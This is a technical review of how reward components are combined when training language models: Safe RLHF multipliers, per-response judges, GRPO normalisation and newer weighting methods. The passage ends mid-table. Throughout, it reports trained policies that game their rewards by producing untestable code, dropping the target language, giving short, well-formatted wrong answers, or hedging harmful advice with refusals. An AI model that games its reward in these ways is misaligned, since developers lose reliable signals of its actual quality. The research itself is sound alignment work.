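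The search sometimes settled on a local peak instead of the best one. The researchers caution that GPT-2 could reach only a small range of threshold pairs, so one of the starting candidates may already have been good. The search would be harder with more components. All of these methods need a trustworthy measure of quality to find the thresholds. For a chat assistant, getting that measure could mean pausing training to collect human ratings.

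### A limit on average harm

For Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on annotators' judgments of helpfulness and a cost model on their separate judgments of harm. The cost model gives unsafe responses a positive score and safe ones a negative score. As Meta did for Llama 2, the researchers used safety labels as well as comparisons, so that the boundary between safe and unsafe would fall in the right place. In the first round, the cost model classified 95.6% of test responses correctly, compared with 55.4% for a version trained only on comparisons. A threshold on that version's scores would have done little to separate safe responses from unsafe ones.

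They would have liked every response to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. Their update works on the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps it positive:

new ln μ = ln μ + step size × μ × (average cost − limit)

They also divide the policy's combined objective by 1 + μ, so that a large multiplier does not make the updates larger. Helpfulness and cost each have half the weight when μ is 1, and helpfulness has a fifth of the weight when μ is 4.

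The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, an open model that follows instructions but has little safety training, in three rounds. In each round they collected new responses and labels, retrained both scoring models and then trained the policy. Before the second and third rounds, they attacked the current policy and added the successful attacks to the prompts. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

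Annotators labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final policy's. Elo ratings from human evaluators imply that people would choose the final policy's response over Alpaca-7B's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. GPT-4's ratings imply 80% and 82%. By the third round, the policy was already safe enough, and training mostly made it more helpful.

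These results come from the whole procedure, including the fresh data and the attacks. To isolate the effect of the multiplier, Dai and colleagues trained policies with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness at the expense of safety, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but improved the policy less than Safe RLHF did.

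In theory this gap is a little surprising. Once a multiplier settles, the policy is training on a weighted sum, and a fixed weight of the same size should allow an equally good policy. The best fixed weight may not have been tested, since the list had nothing between 2 and 5. Moskovitz and colleagues offer another explanation, that learning the weights and the policy together helps. They note that fixing the weights at their ideal values does not guarantee the same result. Either way, the developers did not have to know the right weight in advance.

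The limit alone did not prevent reward hacking. Dai and colleagues write that training for long on the same reward and cost models easily leads to it. So for every method they compared, they evaluated several checkpoints and chose one from before overoptimization began.

### Judges as constraints on each response

In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) applied constraints to individual responses instead of to averages. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at Meta on five kinds of task, including general chat, mathematics and coding, and harmful requests. Each kind had a suitable reward model and its own judges, each of which passed or failed a response. Some judges were programs that compared a mathematical answer with the correct one, ran code through tests or checked whether a response followed a formatting instruction. Others were language models that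 checked for unsafe content, factual errors or needless refusals.

The method, CGPO, has three versions. The one that did best on coding uses this reward:

- σ(score of the response − score of a baseline response) if the response passes every judge
- 0 if it fails any of them

Because σ gives a probability, the reward never exceeds 1, however much the reward model overrates a response. CGPO also shrinks the reward as the policy drifts from its starting model. It subtracts the batch's average reward too, so a failing response becomes less likely whenever other responses in the batch receive a positive reward.

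Xu and colleagues call this constrained training, but it has no multipliers, and the formula is a gate with several conditions. They compared it with PPO on two sets of programming problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with zero and four examples in the prompt.

| Test | Before | PPO | CGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, no examples | 51 | 0.2 | 63 |
| MBPP, four examples | 57 | 62 | 62 |
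| HumanEval, no examples | 15 | 0.6 | 76 |
| HumanEval, four examples | 70 | 66 | 71 |

Without examples, the PPO policy solved almost nothing, which Xu and colleagues describe as severe reward hacking. With four examples, it did about as well as before training, so it had evidently kept its ability to program. It may have learned to write its answers in a format that the tests could not run.

The PPO policy had no judges, but it also used a single reward model trained on the data for all the tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the judges' effect. The researchers isolated it better in a second experiment by rerunning CGPO without judges and keeping everything else the same. After about 180 steps, its scores on the tests without examples also dropped sharply. The judges had therefore prevented a failure that the reward models and the limit on drift did not.

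An example from the paper shows why running the code is useful. The task was to write a function that recognises perfect cubes. The reward model gave 1.8 points to a response that listed cubes by hand and got several wrong, and 0.96 to a short program that Xu and colleagues label as high quality. The program is also wrong, because it takes the square root instead of the cube root. It would reject 27, so a single test on that number would reveal the error.

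The judges were less successful at protecting safety. In the same version of CGPO, needless refusals fell from 16% to 4%, but safety violations rose from 3% to 5%, the highest rate of any method compared. Even with separate constraints for each task, a judge that penalises refusals in general chat may also make the policy more willing to answer harmful requests, because all the tasks update the same network.

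### Safe answers can offset unsafe ones

A limit on the average says nothing about individual responses. In the worked example, a policy that always gives the cautious answer has an average helpfulness of 2. One that gives the unsafe full answer a third of the time has an average helpfulness of 2.33, and its average cost is exactly at the limit:

(1/3 × 2) + (2/3 × −1) = 0

Without a KL penalty, this mixture is the best solution to the constrained problem, so the policy can be unsafe one time in three even when the multiplier works correctly.

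A stricter limit helps but leaves the same loophole. The table shows three batches of ten responses that all meet Safe RLHF's later limit of −3.

| Nine responses | Tenth response | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3 each | −3 | −3 |
| −4 each | 6 | −3 |
| −5 each | 15 | −3 |

A policy can make nine safe responses slightly safer and a tenth much more harmful, and still meet the constraint. It could easily make the nine score as safer by answering harmless prompts in an especially cautious style, which protects nobody. Safe RLHF's final policy produced few harmful responses, so such offsetting was probably not a large problem there, but the constraint does not prevent it.

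Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, propose replacing the multiplier with a fixed penalty:

average helpfulness − λ × max(0, average cost − limit)

The penalty is zero until the average exceeds the limit. Because the formula averages before taking the maximum, none of the three batches in the table would be penalized. If the order were reversed, and each response were penalized for its own excess over a limit of 0, the tenth response would add 6λ to the second batch's penalty and 15λ to the third's, before averaging. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method enforces safety only on average. They argue that a limit on every response would make training brittle by concentrating it on the worst violation.

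Their cost model also reduces the problem by scoring responses from 0 for safe to 1 for unsafe, so a very safe response cannot do much to offset unsafe ones. With a limit of 0.1, for example, no more than a tenth of responses could have a cost of 1. They also describe a check outside training that samples several responses to a prompt and chooses among them, and ten samples were enough in their tests.

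A tail-risk limit restricts the average cost of the worst responses, such as the worst tenth. It is a compromise between limiting the average cost of all responses and limiting the cost of each one. In the table, the average for the worst tenth is −3 for the first batch, 6 for the second and 15 for the third, so a tail limit of 0 would reject the last two. Researchers have used limits like this in other kinds of reinforcement learning. The drawback is that the safety signal in each update comes from only a few responses, since the worst 5% of a batch of 64 is about three.

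CGPO closes the loophole completely because a response that fails a judge earns nothing, regardless of its other scores. But it relies on the judge being right about each response, whereas errors in an average can partly cancel out.

### Errors at the limit

When safety and helpfulness conflict, the best policy under a constraint is usually right at the limit, because any extra safety would reduce helpfulness. Small errors in the cost model therefore matter. If the model underestimates the harm in the policy's responses by one point on average, a policy that appears to be at the limit is actually one point over it. A policy with a margin of a few points would still be within the limit despite the same error.

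Training also makes such errors more likely to matter. A harmful response whose cost is underestimated uses little of the allowed cost and can still be very helpful, so training encourages the policy to produce more responses like it. In the third round of Safe RLHF, the cost model misclassified about one in seven test responses.

This pressure seems to have caused one failure of the first-round policy. When asked for the ideal murder weapon, the policy refused at the start and end of its response, but in between it suggested several weapons and explained what would make a good one. The refusals may have lowered the cost score while the suggestions raised the helpfulness score. Dai and colleagues call this pattern partial harmfulness and regard it as an intermediate stage in improving both helpfulness and safety. The final policy refused without naming any weapon.

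Pandit and colleagues found the opposite error, in which safe responses were rated unsafe. The Safe RLHF cost model rated a response that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" as unsafe, apparently because of its wording. It labelled only 94 of Safe RLHF's own responses to 1,000 prompts as safe, although human reviewers confirmed that at least 714 were. A constraint that relies on such a model would push a policy to avoid sensitive words, whether or not the content was harmful.

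They attribute these errors to how Dai and colleagues trained the cost model. Five responses to one prompt produce ten comparisons but have only five safety labels, so they think the comparisons outweigh the labels and can push a safe response's cost above zero. But in the loss that Dai and colleagues published, every comparison comes with the labels of both responses, so five responses would contribute ten comparison terms and twenty label terms. The false alarms probably have another cause, such as training data with too few harmless uses of alarming words.

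Pandit and colleagues trained their own cost model as a plain classifier on 2,500 labelled examples, many chosen to distinguish alarming words from harmful content. The classifier marked 786 of the same responses as safe, and reviewers agreed with it on 714 of them. Dai and colleagues had also tried a classifier as the cost model and found that it improved harmlessness much less than their combination of labels and comparisons. The choice of examples may therefore matter more than the type of model.

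### Multipliers that oscillate

A multiplier reacts to what the policy has just done, so it tends to adjust late. In the worked example, the two answers earn the same reward when μ is 1/3. By the third step μ is already 0.50, but it keeps rising because the average cost has not yet fallen. The policy then becomes too cautious, μ falls, and the policy goes back to giving full answers.

Moskovitz and colleagues show an All-PPO run in which the multipliers and scores swung widely throughout training. Averaging over several runs had hidden these swings. They found the swings were worst for thresholds in the middle of a component's range, where a proxy point may well lie.

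*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) explains why smaller steps may not fix it. In the simplest problem of this type, one side controls x and tries to raise x × y, while the other controls y and tries to lower it. The balance point is x = y = 0. If both take ordinary steps at the same time, they circle that point and move further from it with every step. With a step size of 0.1, the distance doubles about every 140 steps.

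The average position over the whole run can still be close to the balance point, and the usual guarantees apply to that average. They are of limited use because a developer releases the last policy, which may come from a part of the cycle far from the balance point.

A fixed penalty avoids the cycle because its weight, λ, doesn't change. Suppose the policy could gain at most 10 points of average helpfulness by breaking the limit, and λ is 100. Exceeding the limit by more than 0.1 would then incur a penalty larger than any possible gain, so the best policy never does so. Pandit and colleagues proved a bound of this kind, in which the possible excess shrinks as λ grows. The bound applies to the best policy, which training may not find, and in practice they chose a moderate λ by trial. The penalty also switches between full strength and zero whenever the average crosses the limit, which could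 itself cause some jitter.

In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, their policy beat Safe RLHF about 54% of the time on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness, counting ties as half a win. On 120 unseen jailbreaks, prompts written to get around safety training, it gave 14 unsafe responses and Safe RLHF gave 98. Their own cost model graded the jailbreak responses, so the human comparisons are better evidence. Neither result isolates the effect of the fixed penalty, because the researchers also replaced the cost model.

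Li and colleagues keep the multiplier but have it anticipate the policy's next move. Where the ordinary update uses the latest excess over the limit, theirs uses

2 × latest excess − previous excess

In the third step of the worked example, the average cost was 0.5 above the limit, down from 1.4. The ordinary update raises μ from 0.50 to 0.60. The new update uses 2 × 0.5 − 1.4 = −0.4 and lowers μ to 0.42, because the cost is already falling quickly.

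In a small test with two possible responses and a limit of 30% on one of them, the ordinary method oscillated while the new one converged to the best policy. Li and colleagues proved that the new method's last policy converges to the best one if training can adjust the probability of every response directly and measure averages exactly. For neural networks, they proved only that the last policy ends up in a region around the best one, and the size of that region depends on the errors in the updates.

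They also trained Alpaca-7B with Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models. The ordinary method ended with worse safety, while the new one met the limit and scored better on both models. But they deliberately chose settings to make the ordinary method unstable. The step size for the multiplier was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF, and the policy's learning rate was about five times as high. The experiment shows that the new method works with aggressive settings, which could reduce tuning, but not that Safe RLHF was unstable with its original settings. They also used the same reward and cost models for evaluation, so they could not have detected a policy that had learned to exploit those models' errors.

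## How normalising the scores changes their weights

A Lagrange multiplier changes a component's weight deliberately, but weights can also change unintentionally when training algorithms such as GRPO rescale rewards before updating the policy. If the reward is a sum of several components, rescaling can make a minor one dominate. Llama 2's whitening step was fairly harmless because it rescaled a single score that the rule had already selected.

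### Components that vary more count for more

Suppose a reward adds helpfulness and safety scores with equal weights, and among responses to the same prompt, the helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 5 and the safety scores 1. Most of the difference in total reward between responses then comes from helpfulness, and GRPO learns only from those differences.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved how large the imbalance is. If the components are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between a component and GRPO's advantage is

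standard deviation of the component / standard deviation of the total reward

If helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 5, safety scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, their sum has a standard deviation of √(5² + 1²), or about 5.1. Helpfulness then has a correlation of 0.98 with the total and safety only 0.20, even though both have a weight of 1. A component's influence depends on its weight times its standard deviation, so safety would need a weight of 5 to match helpfulness.

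The variation that matters is between responses to the same prompt. If every response to a harmless question gets a safety score of 0.99, the safety reward doesn't affect training on that prompt, whatever its weight.

### Two successes can count no more than one

GRPO adds up the reward components for each response, subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, shows what this loses in groups of two responses. For example, a response might earn one point for being correct and one for being brief.

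| Total rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 and +1 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 and +1 |

A response that is both correct and brief gets the same advantage as one that is only brief. (Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which gives ±0.71 in both cases.)

A response's advantage in GRPO also doesn't depend on which component earned the points. *BalCapRL* (2026) includes a proof that the response's own scores affect its advantage only through their weighted sum. A long correct answer and a short wrong one in the same group therefore get equal advantages if their weighted sums are equal. That is reasonable for the few developers who would value brevity as much as correctness.

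### How a small weight vanishes

The obvious fix is to give brevity a small weight w:

reward = correctness + w × brevity

Now take a hard prompt where none of eight responses is correct and four are short. The short responses have a reward of w and the others 0, so the mean is w/2 and the standard deviation is also w/2:

- advantage of a short response = (w − w/2) / (w/2) = +1
- advantage of a long response = (0 − w/2) / (w/2) = −1

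The weight w cancels, so brevity has the same effect whether w is 0.1 or 0.01. If only one of the eight responses were short, its advantage would be 2.65, the same as a single correct response would get in a group where nothing else varied.

The weight w limits the influence of the brevity reward again once the group contains a correct response. Suppose w is 0.1, one response is correct but long, four are short but wrong, and three are long and wrong. Their advantages are about +2.62, −0.24 and −0.56, so training now discourages the short wrong answers. The problem therefore arises on prompts that the policy nearly always fails, because most of their groups contain no correct response.

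Li and colleagues, who proposed Trust-Anchored Gating, calculated what this does over a long training run. In their simplified model, the policy can make a short guess, which always earns the brevity reward, or a real attempt, which sometimes earns the correctness reward. No response earns both, and the policy starts out preferring guesses. The table shows how large the brevity weight can be, relative to the correctness weight, before training settles on guessing.

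| Success rate of a real attempt | GRPO | GRPO without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| 30% | below 0.001 | 0.3 |

Without division by the standard deviation, the limit on the weight is the success rate, as one would expect from comparing average rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation brings the limit close to zero on hard prompts. Training sets usually mix easy and hard prompts, so a single weight may not be safe for all of them.

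Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the cancellation on language-model agents doing household tasks in a simulated text world. An agent earned 10 points for completing a task and a small reward for better predictions of what it would observe next. With the prediction reward weighted at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the advantages reached about ±7, ±9 and ±7, with no trend, and the agents completed 1%, 0% and 1% of tasks. In these collapsed runs, agents typically learned to predict almost perfectly by staying in predictable situations. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought the success rate back to that of agents trained without the prediction reward, which is strong evidence that the division caused the collapse.

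The same thing can happen when every response is correct. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes a reward that shrinks slightly with each token of reasoning. If two correct responses have rewards of 0.99 and 0.98, GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1, so training weights saving a few tokens as heavily as solving harder problems. The researchers stopped dividing by the standard deviation, which reduces the advantages in this example to ±0.005.

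However, dropping the division can also make results worse. Liu and colleagues tried it when training a model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the output format. The trained model never used the correct format, compared with 76% of the time under ordinary GRPO. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so the division may have made format differences large enough for the model to learn from. Amplifying a small component is useful when developers want the policy to learn it.

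### Normalising each component first

MO-GRPO, the method in Ichihara and colleagues' paper, normalises the components before adding them:

z for a component = (its score − its group mean) / its group standard deviation

advantage = z₁ + z₂ + …

In the example with standard deviations of 5 and 1, both components now have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. GDPO, which Liu and colleagues published in January 2026, uses the same z values but adds weights and a second normalisation over the whole batch, meaning all the groups in one update:

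total = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

advantage = (total − batch mean) / batch standard deviation

The batch step stops the advantages from growing as developers add components. The next table shows the results of applying the methods to the earlier groups without the batch step. A component that doesn't vary within a group contributes 0.

| Group | GRPO | MO-GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response earns nothing, the other one point | ±1 | ±1 | ±1 |
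| One response earns nothing, the other both points | ±1 | ±2 | ±2 |
| None of eight correct, four short, brevity weight 0.1 | ±1 | ±1 | ±0.1 |
| The same, brevity weight 0.01 | ±1 | ±1 | ±0.01 |

Both new methods give more credit for satisfying two components, but only GDPO preserves the small weight on brevity. Under MO-GRPO, multiplying the brevity score by 0.1 has no effect in any group, because the score's standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. Ichihara and colleagues present this as an advantage because developers don't need to tune the scales. For the same reason, deducting 10 points for an unsafe response instead of 1 makes no difference if safety is a separate yes-or-no component.

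GDPO's batch step divides the scores in every group by the same number, so a group whose answers differ only in brevity still has less influence than one in which only some answers are correct. The weight on brevity would cancel again only if no group in the batch varied in correctness.

Normalising each reward separately can still erase differences between responses. Suppose two of three responses are correct but long, and the third is short but wrong. The z values are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41 for correctness and −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41 for brevity. With equal weights, they add up to zero for each response, although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give nonzero advantages here. With unequal weights, the sums would not be zero.

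### Results for MO-GRPO

Ichihara and colleagues first tested GRPO and MO-GRPO on a simple choice among 50 options with three rewards, whose noise had standard deviations of about 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the two less variable rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three.

They then trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward, BLEURT, measured accuracy. The other measured readability, and its scores varied more. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' translations with those of the untrained models. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B.

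| Training | BLEURT | Readability | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO's readability score rose because the model stopped writing Japanese. The readability formula penalises difficult Japanese words, which English sentences don't contain. In a similar experiment with Chinese, 68.7% of outputs after GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after MO-GRPO.

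MO-GRPO limited the faulty component's influence on training but didn't repair the fault. With a large penalty added for text in the wrong language, GRPO's share of non-Chinese outputs fell to 1.2% and its translations were preferred 71.5% of the time, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. Scaling the rewards with a fixed mean and standard deviation from earlier data also prevented the hacking. Choosing a sensible scale therefore seems to matter more than recalculating the scale for every group.

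In a third experiment, one reward came from a reward model that tends to favour long answers, and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. MO-GRPO moved Llama's first score from 5.26 to 5.28 and left the second at 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues regard staying near the starting model as the right outcome when rewards conflict. The results are equally consistent with the two opposing rewards cancelling out, so that the model learned very little.

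### Results for GDPO

On the tool-calling task, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy when trained with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and its rate of correct formatting was 80.7%, compared with 76.3%. Liu and colleagues also trained three models on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on AIME, a difficult competition, as percentages.

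| Model | Accuracy: before, GRPO, GDPO | Too long: before, GRPO, GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8, 23.1, 29.4 | 91.5, 10.8, 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4, 50.2, 53.1 | 85.6, 2.1, 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7, 54.6, 56.9 | 71.3, 2.5, 0.1 |

GDPO beat GRPO on both objectives, but all three models were still less accurate on AIME than before training. Some loss of accuracy is unsurprising when a model must shorten most of its answers. For the smallest model, both methods reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered under both methods, but it recovered further under GDPO, and under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

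Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from GDPO in *DVAO*. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell from 25.8% to 13.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 33.3% to 14.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model, while at least 97% of answers met the length limit. A plain weighted sum reached 39.0% and 46.3%, and separate normalisation, apparently without the batch step, reached 38.8% and 45.4%. This suggests that the batch step, or their implementation of it, caused the drop. Yet Liu and colleagues found that runs without that step sometimes failed to converge. GDPO's advantage over a plain sum therefore seems to depend on the training setup.

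### Balancing components does not set priorities

Separate normalisation gives more credit for whatever is rare in the group, which may not be what matters most. Suppose one of four responses is short but wrong, two are correct but long, and the last is both long and wrong. With equal weights, the short wrong answer gets +0.73 and each correct one gets +0.42, because only one response was short. GRPO would give all three +0.58.

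Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that giving every reward equal influence is a poor choice when priorities differ, as with safety and style, or when some reward models are less reliable. Li and colleagues later saw MO-GRPO collapse much as a plain sum of the rewards did.

GDPO's weights let developers set priorities, but the policy's behaviour may not closely match them. Liu and colleagues lowered the length weight for DeepSeek-R1-7B from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5, and the share of overlong answers barely changed. The share clearly rose on AIME only when the weight was 0.25. The length reward was so much easier to earn that the policy could collect nearly all of it even at half the weight.

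Gating the length reward, so that it counted only for correct answers, worked better. With the gate, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO with the same gate reached 53.3% accuracy, with 29.2% of answers too long. Changing the weight also had a steadier effect once the gate was in place.

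Verma reached a similar conclusion after four variants of GDPO failed to beat a correctness gate in a small training project, and thought the extra components had diluted the correctness signal. The evidence is weak because one variant crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory.

### Small differences become large ones

Dividing a component's scores by their standard deviation also magnifies differences that may be noise. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four responses. The table uses invented scores with the same pattern.

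| Response | Correct | Safety score | GRPO advantage | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.90 | +1.73 | +0.32 |
| B | 0 | 1.00 | −0.49 | +0.84 |
| C and D | 0 | 0.95 | −0.62 | −0.58 |

All four responses may be equally safe, with the differences in their safety scores coming only from an imprecise safety model. But normalisation turns differences of 0.05 from the mean into z values of ±1.41, which is enough for wrong answer B to outscore the only correct one. A safety weight below about 0.8 would restore the right order here, but this threshold depends on the scores in each group.

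Jiang and colleagues' formula for the advantage's sensitivity to a raw score contains the factor weight / standard deviation. If two components have the same weight and z value, the advantage is ten times as sensitive to the one with a tenth of the standard deviation. A small standard deviation also causes problems in GRPO with a single reward. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, halving the reward's variance doubles the minimum noise in GRPO's update.

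Several methods therefore reduce the weight of components that no longer vary much. He et al. weight each component by its standard deviation divided by its mean. On tool calling, this raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy slightly, from 32.6% to 33.5% with GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% with GDPO.

DVAO multiplies each component's weight by that component's standard deviation. This cancels the division by the standard deviation in the separate normalisation, leaving the ordinary weighted sum with a different divisor. DVAO therefore ranks the responses in a group exactly as GRPO does, but makes smaller updates when the components disagree. If only brevity varies within the group, its weight cancels again.

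Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, instead reduce a component's weight as its average score approaches the maximum. For scores between 0 and 1,

new weight = old weight × (1 − average score)^γ

where γ controls the strength of the effect. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with fewer tokens and compared several methods on four tests.

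| Training | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| DVAO | 40.0% | 508 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| Wang and colleagues' method, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

The researchers' method was the only one to beat the untrained model, but its lead of 2.1 points was no larger than the standard deviation between its training runs. They note that the method doesn't guarantee a component will stay satisfied after training moves on to others.

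This could be a serious drawback for safety, which the experiments did not include. If safety scores average 0.99 and helpfulness scores average 0.5, the formula with γ = 0.75 gives safety about 1/19 of the weight it gives helpfulness. The safety average is high because unsafe responses are rare, but the safety reward is meant to prevent those rare responses.

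## Experiments in which the combination caused reward hacking

A minor reward component can dominate training even if it measures something the developers want. Two 2026 studies examined this failure, called aggregation-induced reward hacking. They trained models on tasks where a program can check the answer and added rewards for simple qualities such as brevity. Because the researchers could measure correctness separately, they could see when the combined reward rose while the answers got worse.

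### Short, well-formatted and wrong

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on 10,000 mathematics problems. They added three scores with equal weights:

- accuracy: 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer
- format: 1 if the response consists of a tagged reasoning block and a tagged answer block, with nothing else
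- length: 1 for up to 2,800 tokens, falling to 0 at 3,000, the longest response allowed

Each score is reasonable, and a good response can earn all three. But between steps 35 and 40 of training, the average combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length scores together therefore rose from about 1.19 to 1.88, out of a possible 2, and most responses were now short and well formatted but wrong.

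Yuan and colleagues explain this in two stages. First, the summed reward doesn't show which component earned the points, so a wrong answer that follows the format and length rules gets 2 points, while a correct answer that breaks both gets 1. In the second stage, which they call shortcut lock-in, most responses are already short and wrong, so few groups contain a correct response for GRPO to reinforce, and accuracy is unlikely to recover.

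The overlap between the format and length rewards probably made the problem worse. A response that reaches the 3,000-token limit before closing its answer block loses both points, so finishing early can earn both. After training with equal weights, the average format and length scores were within half a point of each other on all three test sets. The combined reward may therefore have counted finishing on time twice and correctness only once. The length rule didn't require very short answers, but they are a safe way to finish on time.

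### Weights that follow the scores

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training. It keeps a running average of each component's score and computes three signals from it. With the settings for mathematics, these are:

- shortfall = softplus(5 × (mean of all the averages − this component's average))
- volatility = 1 + standard deviation / average
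- progress = softplus(−5 × latest change in the average)

Softplus(x) is ln(1 + eˣ), which is always positive and grows with x. A component gets a higher weight if it lags behind the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving. AMRP multiplies the three signals for each component and rescales the products so that the weights average 1.

Suppose accuracy averages 0.20, format and length average 0.95, and none of them is changing. The table treats all three as yes-or-no scores.

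| Component | Average | Shortfall | Volatility | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.20 | 2.58 | 3.00 | 2.78 |
| Format | 0.95 | 0.25 | 1.23 | 0.11 |
| Length | 0.95 | 0.25 | 1.23 | 0.11 |

With these weights, the reward for a wrong answer that follows both rules falls from 2 to 0.22, and the reward for a correct answer that breaks both rises from 1 to 2.78.

The next table gives Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average percentage scores on three sets of mathematics problems. DRBO is an earlier method that also changes the weights during training. One version of DRBO favours components that are improving, and the other favours those with low scores.

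| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| DRBO, improving components | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| DRBO, low scores | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

AMRP had the best accuracy but scored about 25 points lower than equal weights on both format and length. On AIME, the hardest test set, only 43% of its responses had the right format. Yuan and colleagues explain that hard problems need longer reasoning, so more responses reach the limit before they are complete.

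AMRP did worse than equal weights on the original reward, which counted all three scores equally. It is an improvement only if accuracy matters more than the other two scores, as it surely does in mathematics. But AMRP raised the weight on accuracy only because accuracy was lagging, and it would do the same for a lagging component that the developers cared about less. Developers can multiply the adaptive weights by fixed priorities, but doubling accuracy's priority relative to the others did not improve average accuracy further (60.2%).

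Both versions of DRBO beat equal weights on all three scores. So a policy with a higher combined reward and better accuracy was possible, but training with equal weights did not reach it, which supports the idea of lock-in.

### How far the evidence goes

The collapse under equal weights depended heavily on the algorithm. Average accuracy fell by 18 points with GRPO, but by only 3.4 with GDPO and 1.6 with PPO. With all three algorithms, AMRP raised accuracy slightly above the untrained model's. The outcome also depended on the model. DeepSeek-Math-7B improved from 8.5% to 15.9% with equal weights and to 18.6% with AMRP, with almost no difference in format or length.

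It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from adapting the weights. Yuan and colleagues report only one other set of fixed weights, 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the other two rewards, which gave 45.9% accuracy. Under those weights, a wrong answer that follows both rules still earns as much as a correct one that breaks both. A fixed accuracy weight of 2 or 3 might have worked nearly as well as AMRP.

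Small differences between results mean little, because most results come from single runs. AIME has only 30 different problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The researchers tested 32 copies of each, but the model always chose its most likely next token, so the copies add little information. Removing the progress signal cut accuracy on AIME from 32.0% to 22.8%. A rise of 0.02 in a component's average changes this signal by only about 7%, so much of that drop may be chance. The main result, on the 500 different problems of MATH-500, is more secure. Equal weights cut accuracy from 86.4% to 72.0%, while AMRP kept it at 86.6%.

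A second task rewarded correct answers and good citations. On ELI5, a set of questions that need long answers, weighting the rewards equally improved citations for two models but reduced correctness from about 22% to 18% for Qwen and 15% for Llama-3.1-8B. In one example from the citation task, the answer in the source passage was "Rob Davies", but the response described a government department, with a proper citation, and never gave the name. AMRP raised correctness on ELI5 to 23.5% for Qwen and 65.3% for Llama. Some of Llama's surprisingly large gain may be overoptimization, because the same automatic checker provided both the reward and the test score.

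The third task was open-ended conversation, where one reward model scored responses for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. These scores tend to rise together, and weighting them equally improved all three. For Qwen, the average rose from 57.9 to 78.9, and AMRP added only 0.6 points. Combining rewards seems much less risky when responses that score well on one component usually score well on the others.

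### Why the easier reward wins

Li and colleagues, who proposed Trust-Anchored Gating, showed mathematically how a reward that is easier to earn can come to dominate training. Their model has two yes-or-no rewards, one for the main task and one for something easier. The simplified model behind the vanishing brevity weight is a special case of theirs.

Suppose the rewards are for correctness and brevity. The policy can guess, make a real attempt, or give a useless response that earns nothing. The table shows one version of the model.

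| Behaviour | Correct and short | Correct only | Short only | Neither | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
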